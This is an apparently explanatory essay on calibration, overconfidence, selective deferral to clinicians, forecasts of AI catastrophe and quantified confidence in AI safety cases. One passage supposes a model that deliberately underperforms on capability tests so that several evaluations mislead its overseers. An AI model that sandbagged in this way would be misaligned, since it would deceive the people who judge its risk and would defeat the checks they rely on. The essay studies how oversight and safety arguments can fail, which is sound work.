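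A cut-off can also exclude a whole group of patients. The program flagged none of the 217 patients with only one or two recorded findings, even though its accuracy on them (19%) was not much lower than on patients with eight to eleven findings (24%). The gap between the top two scores tends to grow with the number of findings, so patients early in diagnosis were very unlikely to get a confident answer.

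### Passing a case to a person

Passing a doubtful case to a person helps only if the person is more likely to get it right. If a reviewer costs C and is right with probability r, and the gains and losses are otherwise the same, acting on the model's answer is better when

p > r − C ÷ (H + B).

When mistakes have serious consequences, the last term is small and the comparison depends almost entirely on r. In simulations of selective answering, r is usually assumed to equal the reviewer's accuracy without AI.

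Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested that assumption with 259 clinicians in nine US states. The clinicians read the records of patients with severe breathing problems and decided whether to treat each of three possible causes. They judged some patients alone. For others, an AI system estimated how likely each cause was. One group saw all the estimates, including wrong ones. For the other group, the system withheld every wrong estimate, along with a few correct ones, and displayed a message that it deferred to the clinician. These are the results for the causes where the system would have withheld its estimate:

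| | No AI | Estimate shown, usually wrong | Estimate withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the wrong estimates recovered part of the lost accuracy, and the remaining difference from 62% could be due to chance. But clinicians missed significantly more needed treatments than they did without AI, about as many as when they saw the wrong estimates. They may have taken a missing estimate as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, although they had all confirmed beforehand that it didn't mean this. The increase in missed treatments was 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and only 2 among those who had, so experience may help. The study used written cases online, and clinicians may be more careful with real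 patients.

A hospital that sets its cut-off based on how accurate doctors are when working alone could therefore pass too many cases to them. Average accuracy isn't enough to choose a cut-off either, because missing pneumonia and giving unnecessary antibiotics aren't equally harmful.

### People who have seen the model's answer

Reviewers often see the model's answer before they decide, which can remove their doubts. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. Some could get advice from an AI model. The researchers had chosen questions that the model almost always got wrong, so relying on it was a poor strategy.

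In the last three experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. The table shows the share of questions people declined to answer.

| Experiment | No AI | With AI | No AI, with money at stake | With AI and money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
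| 3 | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| 4, with the advice shown automatically | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

With no money at stake, people without AI answered 27.5% of the questions correctly, and people with AI only 9.2%. The AI's advice must have led people to answer wrongly on some questions they would have got right on their own. In the second experiment, the only one that measured confidence, people with no money at stake had an average confidence of 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it.

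Money helped a little. In the third experiment, which reminded people of the payments before every question, those with AI asked for advice on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3. Their share of right answers rose from 11% to 16%, and they declined somewhat more often. Money raised the rate of declining by similar amounts with and without AI, although Marcoccia and colleagues had expected AI advice to weaken this effect.

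These payments make the gain from a right answer equal to the loss from a wrong one, so answering pays only when the chance of being right is above 50%. In the third experiment, people with AI were right on 16% of the questions and wrong on about 76%, which cost them an average of 6 cents per question. People without AI lost about half a cent. Those with AI could have avoided the loss by declining every question, but they answered 92%.

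Ten cents is a small incentive, and a doctor or an engineer has stronger reasons to be careful. It's also unclear how much less often people would decline to answer if the advice were usually right, and in that case answering more often could be reasonable. Still, the experiments show that a human reviewer can't be counted on to notice a wrong answer, even when the reviewer would have admitted ignorance without seeing it.

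### Telling people how sure the model is

One reason people rely on wrong answers is that the text gives little sign of which answers are doubtful. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed people a model's answers with its explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be right. The researchers compared these judgements with the model's token probabilities, which participants never saw. For trivia questions, they used the probability the model assigned to "true" when asked whether its answer was correct.

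The models' token probabilities ranked a right answer above a wrong one 75% to 78% of the time. People's judgements did so 59% to 60% of the time, slightly better than chance. People also generally thought the models were more accurate than they were. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers without helping them tell right ones from wrong ones. Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject were no better than others at judging the model's answers to multiple-choice questions on it.

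A second experiment varied whether the explanations began by saying the model was sure, somewhat sure or not sure of its answer, and people's confidence rose and fell accordingly. When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at the cases where this wording matched the token probability, people's confidence was closer to the model's accuracy, and people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This is good evidence that accurate statements of uncertainty help, although the models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, all now old. It also suggests that people lose useful information when a model always sounds sure, as preference training tends to encourage.

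Better judgement of the model's answers did not improve people's own answers. On the multiple-choice questions, participants chose the same answer as the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. They could recognise a doubtful answer but didn't know enough to choose a better one, and the task required them to answer anyway. An accurate "not sure" is more useful to someone who can leave the decision open or ask a person who knows more.

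## How often people are wrong when they are certain

People who check a model's answers or judge its safety rely on their own confidence, and psychologists have measured for decades how often such confidence is justified. In *Knowing with Certainty*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1977) had people answer hundreds of general-knowledge questions and say how likely each answer was to be right. Answers that people called certain were right 72% to 83% of the time, depending on the form of the question. Statements that people gave zero probability were true 20% to 30% of the time.

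One question was whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone. Plous notes in *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* that many people confuse the word with "amethyst". People who do this don't feel they are guessing, because they remember a definite answer that belongs to the other word.

People might have written "100%" loosely to mean "very sure", so participants in the second experiment gave odds instead, which have no upper limit. They judged which of two causes of death, such as leukaemia and drowning, was more common in the United States. The third experiment began with a twenty-minute lecture on how odds relate to probabilities.

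| Experiment | Stated odds of being right | Share right | Odds that would have been accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 100 to 1 | 73% | 2.7 to 1 |
| Second | 1,000,000 to 1 | 90% | 9 to 1 |
| Third, after the lecture | 50 to 1 or more | about 80% | about 4 to 1 |
| Third, after the lecture | 1,000 to 1 | about 83% | 5 to 1 |

When people gave odds of up to about 3 to 1, those odds matched their accuracy fairly well. As their claimed odds rose ten-thousandfold, from 100 to 1 to a million to 1, their actual odds of being right rose only about threefold. People who claimed a million to one were wrong 100,000 times as often as they implied. The lecture may have helped a little, but most of the gap remained.

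In the fourth experiment, Fischhoff and colleagues asked people whether they would bet money on the answers they had rated at 50 to 1 or better. Of 42 people, 39 said yes, and the bets would have cost them more than $140 in total. In a final experiment, 13 of 19 people accepted bets for real money. They were wrong on 12% of those answers, but should have been wrong on at most 2% if their odds were accurate. All 13 would have lost between $1 and $11 if the researchers had collected. Most people evidently meant the odds they gave, though the share who declined to bet rose from 7% to 32% when the money was real.

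People do no better when they give ranges. Plous cites a review of nearly 15,000 judgements in which people gave ranges that they were 98% sure contained the true value. The ranges missed it 32% of the time, 16 times as often as they should have. The language models that Epstein and colleagues tested missed about as often with their 99% ranges. Moore and Healy call this excess certainty overprecision, and find it more persistent than people's tendency to overrate their performance or their standing relative to others.

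### Professionals whose job is judging threats

Most of these experiments used students or volunteers. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) tested nearly everyone attending certain advanced courses, a total of 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. The officials estimated the chances that various statements were true. One statement was that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined.

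Statements that the officials gave a 90% chance were true 57% of the time, and those they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. 96% of the officials would have scored better if they had made every estimate less extreme. All nineteen groups of officials were overconfident, about forecasts as well as facts, and whether they used numbers or words such as "almost certain". A group of 775 people recruited online did about as badly on one of the surveys.

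The gap was 33 percentage points at the top of the scale and 22 at the bottom, so the officials tended to believe whatever statement they were shown. The wording of a question can therefore affect the answer. If one official is asked how likely a system is to fail and another is asked how likely it is to work, both may give figures that are too high.

These were quick survey answers, and officials presumably take more care over real decisions. Analysts in a Canadian intelligence unit were underconfident in an earlier study of 1,514 of their forecasts. In the Good Judgment Project, more than 2,000 volunteers forecast world events, and outcomes they gave a 95% chance happened about 85% of the time. That is much better than the officials' record, but the volunteers were still wrong about three times as often as their forecasts implied.

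### Are the questions unfair?

A general-knowledge quiz is a poor sample of what people know, because quiz writers like surprising answers. *Probabilistic Mental Models* (Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting, 1991) gives the example of whether New York or Rome is farther north. The answer is Rome, but almost everyone says New York. A rule such as "the colder city is farther north" works for most pairs of cities, so a person who trusts it is well calibrated unless the quiz writer has picked out the exceptions.

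To test this, Gigerenzer and colleagues gave 80 German students 50 ordinary quiz questions and 300 questions about which of two West German cities had more inhabitants. They drew the cities at random from the 65 with more than 100,000 people, so the city questions were not weighted toward misleading ones.

| | Quiz questions | Random pairs of cities |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 66.7% | 70.8% |
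| Share right | 52.9% | 71.7% |
| Share right when 100% confident | 72.4% | 90.8% |

On average, people were not overconfident on the random questions. They were overconfident again when the researchers selected city questions as hard as the quiz questions, so the subject matter wasn't the cause.

Critics replied that the random questions were simply easier. *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* (Juslin, Winman and Olsson, 2000) reviewed 95 sets of results from selected questions and 35 from random ones. Average confidence was 73% in both groups, but it exceeded accuracy by nine percentage points on selected questions and by only one on random questions. Among hard sets of equal difficulty, the gap was ten points for selected questions and five for random ones. Selection therefore affects overconfidence even when difficulty is equal, although people were still somewhat overconfident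 on hard random questions.

The other objection is that random error in how people report their confidence can look like bias. Suppose someone has an 80% chance of being right on every answer, but writes 70%, 80% or 90% depending on mood. The answers marked 70% and those marked 90% will both be right 80% of the time, so this person looks underconfident at the bottom and overconfident at the top, even though their average confidence is right. Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, used this idea to explain how studies could find both biases in the same kind of judgement.

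The effect is strongest at the ends of the scale, where random errors can go only one way. Nobody can write more than 100%, so the answers marked 100% include some that should have been marked lower. Their accuracy must therefore fall below 100% even if the person's underlying judgement is perfect. Juslin and colleagues fitted a model of this kind to almost 40,000 answers. With random errors of about 14 percentage points and no underlying bias, the model closely reproduced the calibration curve.

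### What survives at the extremes

Both objections weaken the case that people are overconfident in general, though they weaken it much less for claims of certainty. When the German students were 100% sure, random sampling removed two-thirds of their errors, but they were still wrong 9.2% of the time. Even if random error explains the remaining mistakes, as it may, someone who has to act on "I'm certain" faces the same risk whether the speaker misremembered a fact or wrote down too high a number.

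If false certainty comes from random error, averaging several independent estimates should help, but it won't correct a false memory that many people share, such as the one about absinthe. The only way to correct that is to look up the answer. Gigerenzer and colleagues think failures of memory contribute to false certainty. In their theory, people feel certain when they can recall the facts directly or deduce the answer from them, and otherwise rely on clues. People can therefore feel certain of a false memory, because they can recall it without any sign that it might be wrong.

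People seem to be partly aware that they can be wrong when they are certain. After the test, the students estimated what percentage of their answers at each confidence level were right. For the answers they had marked 100%, they guessed 93%, and the true figure over both sets of questions was 88.8%. In a second experiment with 97 students, 67 said that some of their "100%" answers must be wrong. Most explained in interviews that they were sure of each answer, but knew that a few were wrong and couldn't tell which.

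An overseer could use the same method. Someone who is certain that a model is safe might give a lower figure if asked how many of a hundred equally confident safety judgements would prove correct. At the highest level of confidence, the students' estimates were still too high, but closer to the truth than 100%.

Ordinary users bring a model something like a random sample of everyday problems, but attackers look for requests on which its safeguards fail, much as a quiz writer looks for misleading questions. An overseer's experience of ordinary use may therefore be a poor guide to attacks, and the German students' 27.6% error rate on selected questions may be the more relevant warning.

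### Who does better, and why

Weather forecasters can be right when they are nearly certain. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) describes 1,951 predictions that W. Ernest Cooke, an astronomer for the government of Western Australia, reported in 1906. The predictions he marked "almost certain" came true 98.5% of the time, those he marked as of normal probability 93.8%, and those he marked "doubtful" 78.7%. Anyone who used the forecasts could work out that an "almost certain" prediction was wrong about one time in 67.

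The US Weather Bureau collected far more data in 1967 and 1968. The average gap between the stated probability of rain or snow and how often it happened was three percentage points for the period just ahead and about five for later periods. Forecasters had done worse in a 1951 study in Salt Lake City, where their probabilities of rain or snow were too high across most of the scale, perhaps because people forgive a forecaster more readily for predicting rain that doesn't come than for missing rain that does. The meteorologist Allan Murphy credited the later improvement partly to years of practice with probabilities.

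Plous adds expert bridge players and professional oddsmakers to the list of people who show little or no overconfidence. Like weather forecasters, they get regular feedback on many similar judgements. A bridge player learns within minutes whether a contract succeeded, and then plays another hand. Doctors also see many similar cases, but in a study of pneumonia diagnoses, most of the probabilities they gave were too high. Practice probably helps doctors less when they don't learn how earlier cases turned out.

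Experiments support the idea that good calibration depends on feedback. In a 1958 experiment described by Lichtenstein and colleagues, 14 people judged whether pairs of words were synonyms, antonyms or unrelated. After each session they saw how their confidence compared with their accuracy, and by the fifth session their calibration error had fallen by an average of 48%. Among six people who received no feedback, it rose by 36%. In a later experiment, people who had practised with feedback on other tasks, including lifting weights blindfolded, were better calibrated on the word pairs than people who had practised without it. The skill therefore carried over to some extent, though both groups were small.

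Warnings and rewards do less to reduce overconfidence. Gigerenzer and colleagues told half their students that most people overestimate their knowledge, but this did not measurably change the students' confidence. Offering a prize for the best performance slightly raised confidence without raising accuracy. However, two minutes of training significantly reduced overconfidence among the security officials.

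### Do judges of AI safety get this kind of practice?

People who regularly predict common misbehaviour and keep score could become as well calibrated about it as weather forecasters are about rain. A developer can predict how often a new model will give a certain kind of bad answer, compare the prediction with real use within weeks, and repeat this for dozens of behaviours and every new version. OpenAI's simulated deployments, which Williams and colleagues describe, produce this kind of record of predictions and outcomes.

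Overseers who judge whether a model will cause a catastrophe have few cases to learn from, and feedback is slow. Each developer releases only a handful of major models a year, and each model differs from the last in ways that may matter. If an overseer says a model won't cause a disaster and none follows, that outcome was likely whether the risk was one in a million or one in a hundred. The overseer would also appear to have been right if the model was secretly dangerous but never had the opportunity to do harm. Incidents and near misses provide some feedback, but people can disagree about what they imply.

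Overseers have a great deal to read, which may make them more confident without making them more accurate. In a 1965 experiment that Plous describes, 32 people, eight of them clinical psychologists and the rest students, read a case study in four parts and answered the same questions about the patient after each. After the first part, they were right 26% of the time, with an average confidence of 33%. By the end, their accuracy had not significantly improved, but their confidence had kept rising and more than 90% of them were overconfident. The psychologists did no better than the students. The evidence in a long safety report may bear much more directly on the question than the case study did. Still, a reviewer who is more confident after 200 pages than after 20 should be able to say which pages justified the change.

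An overseer could practice by forecasting things that will soon be known, such as whether outside testers will break a safeguard within a month, and scoring the forecasts. The scores would show whether the overseer's "95%" is reliable for that kind of question, but would be weaker evidence for judging a 99.99% claim about a disaster that has never happened. Most national security agencies don't collect even this easier kind of record, according to *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*.

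### Forecasts of catastrophe near 0 and near 1

Public estimates of the chance that AI will destroy humanity range from nearly 0% to nearly 100%. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, has put it at 99.9% within a hundred years. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, has put it below 0.01%. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared that award with LeCun, said in December 2024 that it was 10% to 20% over the next three decades.

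Yampolskiy's figure means odds of 999 to 1 in favour of extinction, and LeCun's means odds of at least 9,999 to 1 against. The two differ by a factor of about ten million. Unless Yampolskiy and LeCun have different events or periods in mind, at least one of their figures must differ from the odds the evidence supports by a factor of 3,000 or more.

*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, describes a study of groups instead of individuals. Between June and October 2022, the institute brought together 169 people, some of them experts on particular dangers and others superforecasters, who have an excellent record on short-term questions. They gave probabilities for catastrophes from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and had incentives both to be accurate and to persuade one another.

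You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the median estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe was 12% among AI experts and a little over 2% among superforecasters. For human extinction caused by AI, the superforecasters' median was 0.38%, and the experts' was roughly eight to ten times as high. Neither group persuaded the other to change its estimates much. They seem to have disagreed less about the facts than about how to use them. The experts gave more weight to what is unusual about AI, while the superforecasters gave more to how rarely new technologies have caused catastrophes.

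Both medians are far less extreme than Yampolskiy's or LeCun's estimate. But the superforecasters' median of 0.38% still amounts to 99.62% confidence that AI won't cause extinction, or odds of about 260 to 1.

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's shorter-term questions had answers, and the two groups had been about equally accurate overall. Both had expected slower progress in AI than occurred. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities the groups had assigned to the scores that language models later reached.

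| Benchmark | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

Treated as independent, the three results would be about 17 times as likely under the experts' probabilities as under the superforecasters'. But faster progress in language models would raise all three scores together, so the evidence in the experts' favour is much weaker than that. The evidence also concerns what AI can do, and someone can be wrong about the speed of progress and right about the danger, or the reverse. Still, it shows that people with excellent forecasting records on other subjects can put too little probability on changes in AI.

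As with models, there is little evidence on whether people's forecasts of 1% or 0.1% can be trusted. Suppose we had 100 resolved questions of the same kind as the one about extinction. If the true rate was 3%, there would be a 5% chance that none of the events happened, and if it was 0.38%, the chance would be 68%. A hundred questions would begin to separate the two groups' views. We would need about 800 questions, with none of the events happening, to show with 95% confidence that the rate was no higher than 0.38%. The 38 questions covered many subjects and can't settle this, and if extinction happened, nobody would be alive to score the forecasts.

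Official estimates of rare disasters have sometimes been badly wrong. NASA estimated one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches before the space shuttle Challenger broke up on the programme's 25th flight. By the rule of three, 24 successful flights could rule out only a failure rate above about 12%. A disaster within 25 flights is nearly 900 times as likely if the risk per flight is one in 100 as if it is one in 100,000. Plous adds that two months before the Chernobyl accident, a Ukrainian minister put the odds of a meltdown at one in 10,000 years.

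These cases are famous because the disasters happened, so they have the same flaw as a quiz full of trick questions. Many other officials have called a risk tiny and been right, or at least not yet been proved wrong. Similarly, a list of failed predictions of doom can't show how often such warnings are mistaken unless someone also counts the warnings that came true and those that led people to prevent the harm.

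Near-certain doom and near-certain safety therefore need the same kind of support. People in the lecture experiment who gave odds of 1,000 to 1 were right about 83% of the time, and even Cooke, a professional weather forecaster, was right only 98.5% of the time when he was "almost certain". No one has a record of forecasting AI outcomes that would justify 99.9% confidence in doom or safety on judgement alone. Extreme probabilities can be reasonable when we understand the process that produces the outcome, as we do with a lottery. A forecaster who gives one for AI needs a comparably strong argument, beyond feeling certain.

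The laboratory error rates don't, however, justify reading every claim of 99.9% as 83%. In a quiz with two possible answers, someone who knows nothing is right half the time, so 50% is a natural figure to move towards when correcting overconfidence. Forecasts of AI catastrophe have no such agreed starting point. Someone who starts from the record of past technologies will correct extreme forecasts in either direction towards a low number, while someone who thinks that record is a poor guide to AI may correct them towards a much higher one.

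## The chance that a safety argument is itself wrong

A good argument can justify a more extreme probability than anyone's unaided judgement, but only if it contains no serious mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that when experts calculate the risk of a disaster, their figure is the probability of the disaster given that their reasoning is sound. The overall probability also has to cover the possibility that it isn't:

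P(disaster) = P(disaster | sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster | flawed) × P(flawed).

Suppose a safety report puts a risk at one in a million. If there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and a 1% chance of disaster if so, the total is

0.000001 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000011,

or 11 in a million. About ten of the eleven come from the chance of a flaw, so refining the calculation would achieve little. Even if the experts showed that disaster was impossible on their assumptions, the total would still be 10 in a million. Halving the chance of a flaw would cut it to 6 in a million.

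Bloomfield (2024), a specialist in software safety, uses the same formula under the name "chain of confidence" to estimate how often a safety system will fail when needed. Suppose engineers are 99% confident that a system fails at most once in 10,000 uses, and think it would fail at most once in 100 if they are wrong. They should expect about two failures in 10,000 uses, twice their target.

For the space shuttle, allowing for even a small chance that the official risk estimate was wrong would have raised it about a hundredfold. Price (2023) recalls in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the physicist Richard Feynman found engineers at NASA who put the risk of disaster at about one in 100 launches, while the official figure was one in 100,000. Someone who gave the engineers only a 10% chance of being right should have estimated the risk at about one in 1,000.

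### How often arguments are flawed

Ord and colleagues knew of no reliable statistics on errors in risk assessments, so they looked at errors elsewhere in science. Biomedical journals had retracted about six papers in 100,000. A statistical model suggested that the rate would be between 0.1% and 1% if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so Ord and colleagues treat this rate as a lower bound on the rate of serious flaws.

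They divide an argument into its theory, its model (the theory applied to a particular case) and its calculations:

P(sound) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate | theory adequate) × P(calculations correct).

Lord Kelvin wrongly estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because his theory left out the heat from radioactive decay, which was then unknown. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7, so the yield was 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 they had predicted. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric.

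Hospital records give some idea of how often people make simple calculation errors when lives are at stake. About 1% to 2% of drug administrations involve a wrong dose. Ord and colleagues assume that risk analysts are more careful, and suggest about one mistake per 1,000 simple calculations. They also cite a sample of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, but most of those were rounding or copying errors that may not have mattered.

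None of these figures measures the error rate of safety reports. By the rule of three, showing that fewer than one report in 1,000 has a serious flaw would take about 3,000 carefully checked reports without one. But in the worst case, a calculated risk of one in a million can be relied on only if the chance of a flaw is also as low as one in a million, and these figures make that hard to believe.

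### Could a particle collider destroy the Earth?

Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened in New York, physicists considered whether its collisions might create strange matter, a hypothetical substance that could convert the planet into more of itself. An influential analysis relied on the similar collisions that cosmic rays cause in space. If those collisions produced dangerous strange matter, some of it would end up inside new stars and destroy them, and astronomers would see more exploding stars than they do. The analysis put the risk below two in a billion per year.

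Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in this reasoning. If each step has a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error is 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2004) had already criticised the safety reviews, arguing that the most conservative assumptions in one of them could not support a bound lower than about one in 37,000.

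The safety case also had a flaw that nobody noticed until the collider had been running for five years. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom then pointed out that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody would be alive to observe its destruction. They corrected for this and put the risk below one in a trillion per year, which was lower than the original bound.

Ord and colleagues asked how reliable the safety argument for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) would have to be. They supposed, for illustration, that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion people alive at the time, this limits the chance of destroying the Earth to about one in 6.5 million. If the safety argument had a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster if it was flawed would have to be below 0.15%. They thought nobody had justified a figure that low and concluded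 that the safety report should not settle the question. The LHC has since run without destroying the Earth, but that was by far the most likely outcome even if they were right.

### How much risk is left if the argument fails?

The chance of disaster if the argument is flawed is the weakest part of this reasoning, and Ord and colleagues admit it is the hardest figure to estimate. The table shows how much it affects the overall risk when the calculated risk is one in a million and the chance of a flaw is one in a thousand.

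| Chance of disaster if the argument is flawed | Total risk, per million |
|---|---|
| 10% | 101 |
| 1% | 11 |
| 0.1% | 2 |
| 0.01% | 1.1 |
| One in a million | 1 |

A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, as the RHIC case suggests. If every typing error counts as a flaw, flaws will be common, but disaster will be very unlikely given one. If only errors that destroy the argument count, flaws will be rarer, but disaster will be more likely given one. Combining the high flaw rate from the first definition with the higher risk from the second would be a mistake.

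If a safety argument fails, the risk depends on what else we know. Ord and colleagues use this point to answer the objection that their reasoning would forbid even dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that it is harmless. There is no plausible way for a falling pencil to destroy the world, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel out. A physicist might argue something similar about colliders, but the argument is harder to make about a model that can find and exploit software flaws, because people already know how that could cause harm.

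A flaw could also mean that the experts overstated the risk. Ord and colleagues accept this, but reply that an estimate of one in a million can fall by at most one in a million and can rise by far more. The effect is reversed near 100%, so allowing for mistakes should also make us less confident in an argument that catastrophe is 99.9% likely. *Small Theories and Large Risks* (Ćirković, 2012) considers improbable theories that predict disaster with high probability. If a theory has a one in 10,000 chance of being right and implies a 90% chance of disaster, it adds 90 in a million to the total risk, even though nearly everyone rejects it. Ćirković finds no simple rule for deciding which of these theories to take seriously.

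Ord and colleagues' argument could be wrong too. Suppose there is a 90% chance that it is wrong and we should take safety reports at face value. If a report gives a risk of one in a billion and their method would raise it to one in a million, the weighted average is about one in ten million, still 100 times the report's figure.

Price applies similar reasoning to people who dismiss the risk of catastrophe from AI. Price suggests one in 10 million as a rough limit on acceptable risk, which is about the rate of serious accidents per commercial flight. If an argument that AI is safe has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of catastrophe given a flaw must be below one in 10,000 to meet this limit. Price doubts that those who dismiss the risk have estimated how likely they are to be wrong. This reasoning shows how much evidence someone needs before ignoring the risk, but it doesn't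 show that the risk is high.

### Seven parts, each 99.3% certain

Safety cases for AI also have many steps. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), Barrett, Fox and colleagues tried to work out how confident a reader should be in one. They used Assurance 2.0, a method from Bloomfield and the computer scientist John Rushby. The manifesto that introduced it, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), says traditional safety cases flounder when applied to autonomous systems that use machine learning.

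In Assurance 2.0, developers first break the main claim into smaller claims until each rests directly on evidence. If all the parts are true, the main claim must follow. Reviewers then look for "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt some part of the argument. The developers answer them, change the system, or show that the remaining doubts are too small to matter. They estimate probabilities only after this.

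Barrett and colleagues examined a fragment of an argument that a model poses no unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. The fragment claims that if a new type of AI-enabled attack appears, the developer will detect it and take the model offline within seven days. This allows one day to detect the attack, five to update the safety case, and one to shut the model down. Each step needs evidence and a supporting condition, such as that a shutdown drill resembles a real emergency. The steps must also follow one another without delay. The claim therefore depends on seven parts, all of which must hold.

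If the parts are independent, we multiply their probabilities. For 95% confidence in the whole, with equal confidence p in each part,

p⁷ = 0.95, so p = 0.9927.

The other calculation adds up the doubts, where doubt is 1 minus confidence:

1 − 7 × (1 − p) = 0.95, so p = 0.9929.

Either way, each part needs about 99.3% confidence, or odds of about 140 to 1. In the causes-of-death experiment, people who gave odds of 100 to 1 were right 73% of the time. An argument with 100 parts would need 99.95% confidence in each. For 99.9% confidence that all seven parts here are correct, each would need about 99.99%.

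Only the product assumes independence, although Barrett and colleagues write that both calculations do. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, note that subtracting the sum of the doubts from 100% gives a lower limit on confidence, however the parts are related. With 95% confidence in each of seven parts, confidence in the whole is 70% if the parts are independent, 65% if no two can fail together, and 95% if they always fail together. The product may therefore be too pessimistic when one team and one budget support all three steps of the shutdown plan.

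### Parallel arguments and shared premises

A safety case is much less likely to fail when any one of several arguments would be enough. For the LHC, physicists argued that any tiny black holes would evaporate at once. If they didn't, they would have to lose their electric charge quickly to be dangerous, which current physics suggests they couldn't do. And if they could, black holes able to consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see. If each argument had an independent 10% chance of failing, the chance of all three failing would be one in a thousand.

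A shared premise can remove most of the benefit of having several arguments. Suppose two arguments each have a 1% chance of failing. If they are independent, both will fail one time in 10,000. If half of each argument's failures come from a premise they share, both will fail about one time in 200. Adding more arguments that depend on the same premise can't reduce the chance that they all fail below the chance that the premise is false. For example, three teams might each test a model and conclude that it can't carry out a cyberattack, but if the model deliberately underperforms on tests, all three results are misleading.

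Bloomfield and Rushby give an example from ordinary software, where a program and its expected test results come from the same specification. A mistake in the specification can let a faulty program pass. With their illustrative probabilities, a faulty program passed 33% of the time. Requiring strong evidence that the specification was testable cut this to 13%.

They no longer recommend the product or the sum of doubts for general use, because both give very low confidence for any long argument, whatever its structure. Instead, they choose a formula based on how the parts support the claim. The table shows some of their results for three parts with confidence of 90%, 85% and 80%.

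| How the parts support the claim | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| All are needed, and nothing is known about how they are related | At least 55% |
| All are needed, and they are independent | 61% |
| Each covers a separate, equally important set of cases | 85% |
| They rule out the same doubts | 90% |
| They rule out doubts independently of one another | 99.7% |

The choice of formula therefore matters more than small changes in the inputs, and a developer who wants a high figure has an incentive to describe the parts as independent. In the shutdown example, Bloomfield and Rushby agree that multiplying is correct, because each step has to succeed after the one before it. With Barrett and colleagues' illustrative inputs, the product is only 22% confidence.

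Averaging can hide a weak part of an argument. If we are 99% confident that a system can handle each of 19 hazards and 80% confident that it can handle a twentieth, the average is 98%. That is a fair estimate of the chance that the system can handle a hazard picked at random. However, the chance that it can handle *every* hazard is at most 80%. Critics of earlier methods raised a similar problem, and Bloomfield and Rushby reply that reviewers would reject a very weak part before anyone calculated a probability. But reviewers might well accept a part with 80% confidence.

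Bloomfield and Rushby's treatment of parallel arguments can also be too pessimistic. In one example, they combine 95% confidence from testing that a program has no unreachable code with 90% confidence from automated analysis to get 99.5%. They then multiply by 90%, their confidence that the two methods are different enough, and get 89.5%, which is lower than the confidence from testing alone. The combined figure should be at least 95%, because the test results still count even if the methods overlap.

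### Confidence in a claim about probability

A safety claim may contain a probability, which is different from confidence in the argument for that claim. Barrett and colleagues compare this to a weather forecaster who predicts sunshine and whose record shows that such forecasts are right 95% of the time. The 95% describes how reliable the forecasting is, and is separate from any probability in the forecast.

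Suppose a developer claims that the chance of a catastrophic cyberattack is one in 10,000, and is 95% confident in the argument. This doesn't mean that there is a 5% chance of catastrophe. If the chance would be 1% in the event that the argument is wrong, the total is

0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0006,

or about six in 10,000. An overseer needs both of the developer's figures to work this out, as well as an estimate of the risk if the argument fails. Developers can also trade one figure for the other. They will find it hard to support a claim that a model poses no cyber risk at all, but may be able to show with more confidence that the chance of losses above a certain amount is no more than 1%.

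### A panel of models as judges

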